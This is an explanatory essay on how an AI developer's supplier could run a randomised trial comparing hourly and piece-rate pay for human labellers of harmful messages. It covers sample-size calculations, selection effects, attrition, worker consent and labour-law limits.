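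How researchers count output can considerably change the measured effect of a pay scheme. In Herbst's experiment, the earlier estimate that fixed pay reduced output by 6.4% was based on every completed sentence. The latest version of his paper counts only correct sentences and puts the loss at 8.7%, although other revisions may have contributed to the change.

The developer should also choose its statistical test in advance, and it can use old data to find a good one. In a trial of teachers' pay in Rwanda, Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2021, *Recruitment, effort, and retention effects of performance contracts for civil servants*) added simulated effects to the data before learning which teachers had which contract, then checked which tests detected those effects most often. For one question, the test they chose helped as much as more than tripling the sample would have. A developer could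 do the same with last year's labellers, split into two simulated groups.

### Advertising one scheme and paying another

If the supplier advertises hourly jobs to some people and piece-rate jobs to others, any difference in their care will combine the contract's effect on effort with its effect on who applies. To separate the two, the supplier can randomly choose which contract each person sees in the advertisement, then randomly choose again which contract each recruit gets. Both advertisements can list the bonus as "up to $10 a week for accuracy", so the supplier can choose later how to describe it.

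Suppose workers miss these shares of the harmful messages:

| | Actually paid by the hour | Actually paid by the message |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for hourly pay | 12% | 17% |
| Applied for the piece rate | 15% | 20% |

The piece rate raises the miss rate by five percentage points among people who answered the same advertisement, which is the effort effect. Among people on the same contract, those who applied for the piece rate miss three points more, which is the selection effect. A supplier that hired one group on each contract would see miss rates of 12% and 20%, and might attribute all eight points to the contract. A developer that only wants to change the pay of its existing team can skip the advertisements.

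Leaver and colleagues used this design for teaching jobs. They advertised either performance pay or a fixed bonus in 18 local labour markets, then randomly assigned 164 schools to one or the other. Performance pay gave the best fifth of teachers 100,000 Rwandan francs (about $136), while the fixed bonus gave everyone 20,000. New recruits also got 80,000 francs for staying until the end of the year, so a recruit who had hoped for the 100,000 but was assigned the fixed bonus could still get that much. Nobody turned down the new contract, and the researchers found no sign that the surprise affected people's work.

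By the second year, performance pay had raised pupils' learning by 0.16 standard deviations through teachers' effort alone, and by 0.20 when its effect on who was recruited was included. The recruits it attracted gave less money to pupils in a game designed to measure motivation, but they taught at least as well as other recruits. Applicants for labelling jobs who seem keener on money may therefore not be worse labellers.

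Ensuring that no labeller loses out is harder, because which contract pays more depends on how fast the labeller works. A fast worker who does 60 messages an hour would earn $500 for 1,000 messages on the piece rate, but only about $333 by the hour. A slow worker who does 30 an hour would earn $500 on the piece rate and about $667 by the hour. Either could lose about $167 by being assigned the contract that pays them less, so paying everyone $170 to join would cover the loss for both of them and for anyone whose speed is in between.

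The supplier shouldn't promise hourly workers that it will match what they would have earned on the piece rate. With that promise, fast workers would again earn more by hurrying, and the trial would no longer compare two contracts. The supplier can make up any remaining shortfalls after the last week.

### How many workers?

Suppose the developer wants to detect a rise in accuracy from 85% to 88%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance (the trial's power) of detecting the rise if it is real. If every label were independent of the others, the number needed in each group would be

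(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.85 and p₂ is 0.88. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. This gives 7.84 × 0.2331 / 0.0009, or about 2,030 labels.

But labels from one worker are not independent. A careless worker gets many of them wrong, so the fiftieth label adds less information than the first. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard correction, which multiplies the number of labels by

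1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here n is the number of labels per worker, and ρ is the share of the variation in labels that comes from differences between workers. If each worker gives 50 labels and ρ = 0.1, the multiplier is 5.9, so the developer needs about 12,000 labels in each group, or 240 workers.

Collecting more labels from each worker does little to reduce the number of workers needed. With 100 labels each, the trial would still need about 221 workers per group, and it would need at least 203 however many labels each worker produced. *How to design efficient cluster randomised trials* warns that extra observations from the same cluster (here, the same worker) can add almost nothing. A supplier with only 150 labellers per group can't make up the shortfall by having them work longer. It would have to look for a larger effect or find another way to reduce the noise.

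Measuring every worker's accuracy before the trial is one way to reduce the number of workers needed. Suppose each worker first labels a paid batch containing another 50 test items, and the correlation (ρ) between workers' underlying accuracy in the two periods is 0.8. A formula from Rutterford and colleagues then cuts the requirement from 240 workers per group to about 130. The developer can estimate ρ from old labels, which is safer than guessing because the trial would need about 440 workers per group if ρ were 0.2.

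The four groups need only 120 workers each, because both main comparisons can use all 480 people. The first compares everyone on hourly pay with everyone on the piece rate, whatever their bonus description. The second compares the two bonus descriptions, whatever the contract. However, testing whether loss wording works better under one contract than the other would take four times as many people, or 1,920, to detect an effect of the same size.

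The bonus descriptions are also likely to have a much smaller effect than the contracts. In this design, a three-point rise is about a quarter of a standard deviation in workers' scores. Loss wording had an average effect of 0.02 standard deviations in earlier field experiments, and detecting an effect that small would take roughly 39,000 workers per group. If the trial found no difference between the descriptions, the developer could conclude only that any effect was probably not large.

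### When harmful items are rare

The developer mainly wants to know how many harmful messages workers catch, so only harmful messages count towards the sample. If 2% of messages are harmful and each worker labels 50, each worker sees one harmful message on average. Detecting a rise in the share caught from 85% to 88% would then take about 2,030 harmful messages, and so about 2,030 workers, per group, instead of the 240 workers needed if every message counted.

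| Messages per worker | Harmful ones, at 2% | Workers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2,030 |
| 250 | 5 | 570 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 295 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 240 |

With 590 workers reviewing 1,000 messages each, as in the 1,000-message row, experts might have to read up to 590,000 messages to find the harmful ones before anyone could count the misses. The supplier therefore plants ten known harmful messages a week for each worker. Each worker sees 50 of them over five weeks, so 240 workers per group are enough. The disadvantage is that planting messages makes harm look more common than it is.

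Pay for the 480 workers would come to about $346,000 if everyone worked at the expected pace and passed every week. Joining payments account for about $82,000 of that. Most of the rest pays for labels the developer needed anyway.

### Workers who talk, leave or get used to the scheme

The calculations assume that each worker responds only to their own pay. If piece-rate workers learn that others get a secure hourly wage, they may become resentful and less careful, and the developer would wrongly attribute this to the piece rate. By 2010, Horton and colleagues had checked workers' forums for over a year without finding any mention of their account name. They recommended running experiments quickly, keeping them unremarkable and not warning workers against talking, because a warning might only make them curious.

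A five-week trial of AI work would be much harder to hide from workers today. *Breaking Even March 18* (2026), an issue of the AI gig work newsletter Breaking Even This Week, analysed 684 conversations from a single week, and its main story was whether platforms pay reliably. The supplier should assume that workers will discuss their pay with each other, and ask them at the end of the trial what they had heard about other people's pay.

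The developer could also give everyone in a team or chat group the same contract. But teammates share a manager and habits, which makes their labels alike. Even if the correlation between teammates' labels were only 0.01, a trial with teams of 20 would need about 31 teams, or 630 workers, in each trial group. A supplier with 30 teams or fewer in total also needs statistical methods suited to so few teams. For yes-or-no outcomes, Thompson (2022) recommends comparing the teams' average scores or using a model adjusted for the small number of teams.

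Workers may take extra care at first because the scheme is new, so the developer can decide in advance to leave the first week out of the main comparison. That leaves 40 planted harmful messages per worker, and the test then needs only about ten more workers per group.

Other effects take longer to appear. In Rwanda, the effort effect was 0.11 standard deviations across both years but 0.16 in the second, so a one-year trial would probably have underestimated it. Five weeks of work at five hours a week is also weak evidence about people who read threats full-time. The supplier could keep some workers on their assigned contracts for six months to look for fatigue.

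A pay scheme can look better than it is if less careful workers quit. Suppose a group has 240 workers, and half catch 90% of harmful messages while the other half catch 80%, for an average of 85%. If 40 of the less careful workers quit, the average rises to 86% although nobody has become more careful. The developer should report how many people leave each group and compare the leavers' scores from the first batch.

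To prevent dropouts, Horton and colleagues started with a tedious but well-paid task and withheld the fee from anyone who didn't finish the experiment. This worked for short jobs, but it would be a bad idea here because departures are among the things the developer needs to measure, and data workers already lose too much pay for work they have done. The supplier should pay for the first batch whether or not the worker stays.

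### Fairness, consent and the law

Researchers don't always tell online workers that they are in an experiment. Herbst told his typists only after they had finished, and Horton and colleagues see secrecy as an advantage because people may act differently when they know someone is studying them. Secrecy is easier to defend in a five-minute job, where a surprise could only raise pay, than in an experiment that affects five weeks of someone's income.

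A reasonable compromise would be for the supplier to tell applicants that it is comparing ways of paying people and will choose their contract at random, and to tell them the least they could earn. It needn't say which result it expects. People who refuse should keep their access to other projects, because otherwise they have little real choice. The supplier could let everyone work under both contracts in a random order, which would even out their pay. But if the first contract crowds out workers' own motivation, that could still affect their work under the second.

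The trial also shouldn't become a search for the lowest wage that people will accept, since a developer can learn how contracts affect care while offering only wages it would be willing to make public. Horton and colleagues offered workers between 1 and 25 cents to copy out another paragraph, and estimated from their answers that half would do such work for 14 cents an hour or less. *Daily Turking* (2021) argues that finding such a minimum could help clients exploit low-paid workers.

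The promised minimum has to cover all the time people spend on the job. AlgorithmWatch quotes a 2022 study in which platform workers in the Global South spent 22.7 hours a week on a platform, about a third of them unpaid. If a third of the time went unpaid in this trial, $20 an hour would come to about $13. Advertised rates can mislead in other ways too. In Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, a mathematician describes work advertised at $50 an hour in which half the assigned tasks paid $25.

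The law may rule out some versions of the trial. In the United States, the Fair Labor Standards Act allows employers to pay by the piece, but an employee's average hourly earnings for the week must still reach the minimum wage. If the minimum were $15 an hour, the supplier would have to top up the pay of anyone on the piece rate who averaged more than two minutes a message. Working even more slowly would not reduce their hourly pay, so the trial could underestimate how much a piece rate discourages care. The supplier could choose to give independent contractors the same minimum.

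Describing pay as something the worker might lose can cause legal trouble even when the sums are identical. In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 generally bars employers from deducting money from wages unless the law or the contract allows it, or the worker has agreed in writing beforehand. If the contract makes the weekly $10 part of the wage, taking it back may count as a deduction. The contract could instead make the $10 due only when the worker passes. The weekly message could still truthfully describe it as money set aside that the worker will lose by failing. Labellers are often spread across several countries, so the supplier would need legal advice for each country before advertising the jobs.
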